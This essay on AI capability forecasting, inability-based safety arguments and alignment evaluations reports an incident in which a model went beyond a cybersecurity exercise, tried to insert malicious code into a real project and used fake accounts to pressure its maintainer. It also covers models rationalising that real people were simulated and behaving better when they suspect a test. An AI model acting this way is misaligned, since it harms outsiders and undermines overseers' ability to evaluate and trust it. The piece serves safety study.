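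AI 2027, published in April 2025, at first seemed to forecast progress that was too fast. The best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench was then about 64%, and the scenario forecast 85% by the end of that summer. In August, Aaron Staley noted in a comment under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, that the best score had risen only to 75%, about half the expected gain. Fifteen months later, Lifland and colleagues found that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model, from less than three months before, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance.

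Greenblatt made similar errors. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that month. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), was also too low. It gave a median horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR's rough estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already made that median look too low. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week is close to 40 hours. The seven-month trend would have given less than 20 hours, so it would have worked well as a minimum in this case.

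These forecasts concern tests and research speed, not AI's use in the economy, which also depends on whether businesses trust a system, pay for it and reorganize work around it. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, but employers could take much longer to use it.

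OpenAI's data on tasks that its researchers delegated allow a rough check of the pace on real work. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. At 80% success, however, the horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. At that rate it would take a year and a half to double.

These are rough estimates, but they fit Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The agents' ability to finish long tasks seems to have improved faster than their dependability on short ones. A company that needs dependable work should therefore not rely on the 3.6-month figure from METR's chart.

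The cautious pace to assume depends on whether faster progress would help or hurt. A firm that needs AI to take over two-week projects by next December should have a plan in case no model can. A bank whose defenses work only because today's models can't break them should prepare for the 3.6-month trend or faster progress.

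## What can a lower bound on ability tell us about safety?

A bank whose defenses hold only because today's models can't break them is relying on an upper limit on what models can do. So is a developer that releases a model on the grounds that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. Tests of AI mostly provide lower limits, which are good evidence that a model is dangerous but poor evidence that it is safe.

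### Proving that a model can, and proving that it can't

To show that a model can do something dangerous, a tester needs one method that gets the model to do it. To show that it can't, the tester would have to rule out every method, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Write $s(m,e)$ for the success rate of model $m$ on a dangerous task with elicitation $e$. The model's ability is the best rate that any elicitation could produce:

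$$c(m) = \max_e s(m,e).$$

A test without cheating or lucky guesses measures one value of $s(m,e)$, which can't exceed $c(m)$. If the result is above the level a company considers dangerous, the ability is too, but if the result is below that level, the ability could still be above it.

A finding that models can do something dangerous also holds for longer than a finding that they can't. If a model has built a working software exploit, the field claim implies that some model will be able to do so later. But a finding that no model can build one applies only to the models and methods available at the time.

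METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The tasks did not provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But that judgment also drew on the trend in earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

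Even if a model had failed 38 tasks drawn at random from some kind of work, its true success rate on that work could still have been as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of producing at least one success. A model this unreliable would be useless in an office, but it might still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict risk in real use. It adds that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

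### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is a case that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a given harm. The developer describes the harm, works out which skills it would take, and tests the model on easier tasks that need the same skills. If the model fails those tasks even with good elicitation, it presumably can't cause the harm either. (Jaggedness weakens this last step, since a model can fail an easy version of a task and still do a hard one, as with the 15 puzzle.)

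The great advantage of the argument is that if a model can't design a weapon, it doesn't matter how the model tends to behave or what its users intend. But the argument no longer works once a model passes the tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer then needs another reason to think the model is safe.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model lacked the ability, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small, coarse staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

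Anthropic's next report came out in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much more access to internal data for this review, so part of the change may be due to better evidence rather than better models.

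In October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argues there that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting most of their behavior was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment that remained. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

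Anthropic had the right to veto this review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A bigger limitation is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples the public could not see, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety argument that relies mainly on a model's inability to cause harm may not hold for a more able model. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is inclined to cause it (a 10% chance), able to cause it (1%) and able to get past the safeguards (50%). The overall chance is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe and nothing else changes, the overall chance is 2.5%, fifty times as high. A more able model might also be better at getting past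 safeguards, which would raise the risk further.

### Margins, repeated tests and forecasts

Companies try to find out that an inability argument is about to expire before it does. They set a warning level below the dangerous one, test new models repeatedly, and forecast how much ability could grow between tests. If ability is measured by time horizon, which doubles every $d$ months, and tests are $T$ months apart, the dangerous level has to be at least

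$$2^{T/d}$$

times the warning level. With tests every six months, that is a factor of 1.8 if horizons double every seven months, and 3.2 if they double every 3.6 months. The measured horizons could themselves be off by a factor of 2.3, which raises the safer margin to about 7.3. A company that considered a 160-hour horizon dangerous would then need its warning to trigger at about 22 hours, so it would need tests that work at that length.

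Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used the same reasoning. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level, so a model that passed one test should be tested again before it became dangerous.

The company is now on version 3 of that policy, and it published risk reports in February and August 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. On Calvin's reading, the policy no longer commits the company to stop unilaterally if an inability argument fails before Anthropic has something to replace it.

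Companies can still slow down without such a commitment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after that summer's incidents. But outsiders can't count on a voluntary decision as they could on a rule. Companies can also change their warning levels. In its August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold, but revisions make it harder to track how much of the margin is left from one report to the next.

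Developers also have to forecast, because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early case. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Without that scope, Anthropic would have been treating what current models can't do as an upper limit on every later model.

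Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to twelve. That rise would have used up about three-quarters of a 3.2-fold margin meant to last six months. But the 95% range that Cotra gives for the newer model started at 5.3 hours, so the true gain may have been very small. A company relying on these estimates couldn't tell whether it had most of its margin left or almost none.

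Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI research might suddenly lead to far more capable systems. Anthropic's report lists the related limitation that abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

### Does good behavior carry over to the next model?

Once a model can cause a harm, its developer has to argue that it won't, or that safeguards will stop it. One argument in Anthropic's August report is that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe, unnoticed misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This treats the conduct of earlier models as a minimum for later ones. It is reasonable as one piece of evidence, because Anthropic trains successive models in similar ways. But UK AISI calls finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what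 they can do.

In April 2026 the safety record looked fairly good. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four earlier models would sabotage research and found no confirmed cases.

In July, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Those conditions explain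 how the model could reach outsiders, but not why it targeted them. The April study had looked for a different kind of misconduct, so its clean result gave little information about this one.

The institute then replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

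The same model often said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Testers who only asked the model about its values would therefore have missed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the project's use of AI coding tools, and that these always favored continuing. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it biased the model's reasoning, though they had no access to the training process.

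To see how common this conduct was, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each one attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs that reached the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
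| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in the three Claude models released later. OpenAI's models got worse with each version. (The Opus 4.8 figure may be too low, because that model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

### Why the improvement is hard to interpret

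The newer Claude models also recognized much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its low rate of bad behavior is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognizes a test, recognizes a share $q$ of tests, and attacks at rate $r$ the rest of the time. The measured rate is then

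$$(1-q)\,r.$$

The measured rate falls if $r$ falls or if $q$ rises, but only a fall in $r$ is a real improvement. A model that attacks 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and recognizes 80% of tests, has a measured rate of 1%, the same as Opus 5. If $r$ were still about 60%, Opus 5 would have to recognize about 98% of tests for awareness alone to explain its 1% rate. Some real improvement is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain.

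A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to $q$. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but others may reflect suspicions that the model had not written down.

The models' reasons for stopping are also evidence of improvement. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Those are better reasons to stop because they still apply when the obstacles are gone. But a model that suspected an alignment test might give the same reasons. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the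 institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. Cotra, writing about alignment benchmarks in general, raises the possibility that training has simply taught models to do well on them.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had believed they were real. But the attacks still went beyond its instructions. And in the July incident, a model called real people simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

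Good results also can't rule out rare failures. Opus 5.5 reached the final step in none of its 300 runs. That is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, and perhaps more, because the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios. A test of this size would usually miss a rate of one in a thousand, which would matter a great deal over a million real tasks.

### Propensity can move either way

A more capable model can behave worse even if its inclinations are the same. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and a more capable model could get past them. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Any safety argument based on GPT-5.5's clean record therefore rested partly on the model's inability, and that part stopped holding once the obstacles no longer prevented attacks.

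Training can also change a model's inclinations. Rewarding finished tasks may encourage a model to ignore limits, while training against such behavior may reduce it within a single release. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be more capable than its predecessor, but shelved it because its conduct was in some respects worse.

Storing old models keeps their abilities available but does much less to ensure that future models behave well. A person with a hard problem can choose whichever model solves it, so the best available model determines which problems people can solve. Harm depends on which models people run, and one badly behaved model in wide use can cause it even if many well-behaved ones exist. Keeping Opus 5.5 on a hard drive wouldn't make its successor behave well, though a company could go back to it if the successor behaved badly.

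A company that replaces a model therefore has to test how the new one behaves and limit what it can access. UK AISI says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and the same precaution makes sense for agents doing real work. An agent without internet access or passwords can't attack outsiders even if it is inclined to, until it is capable enough to get around those limits.
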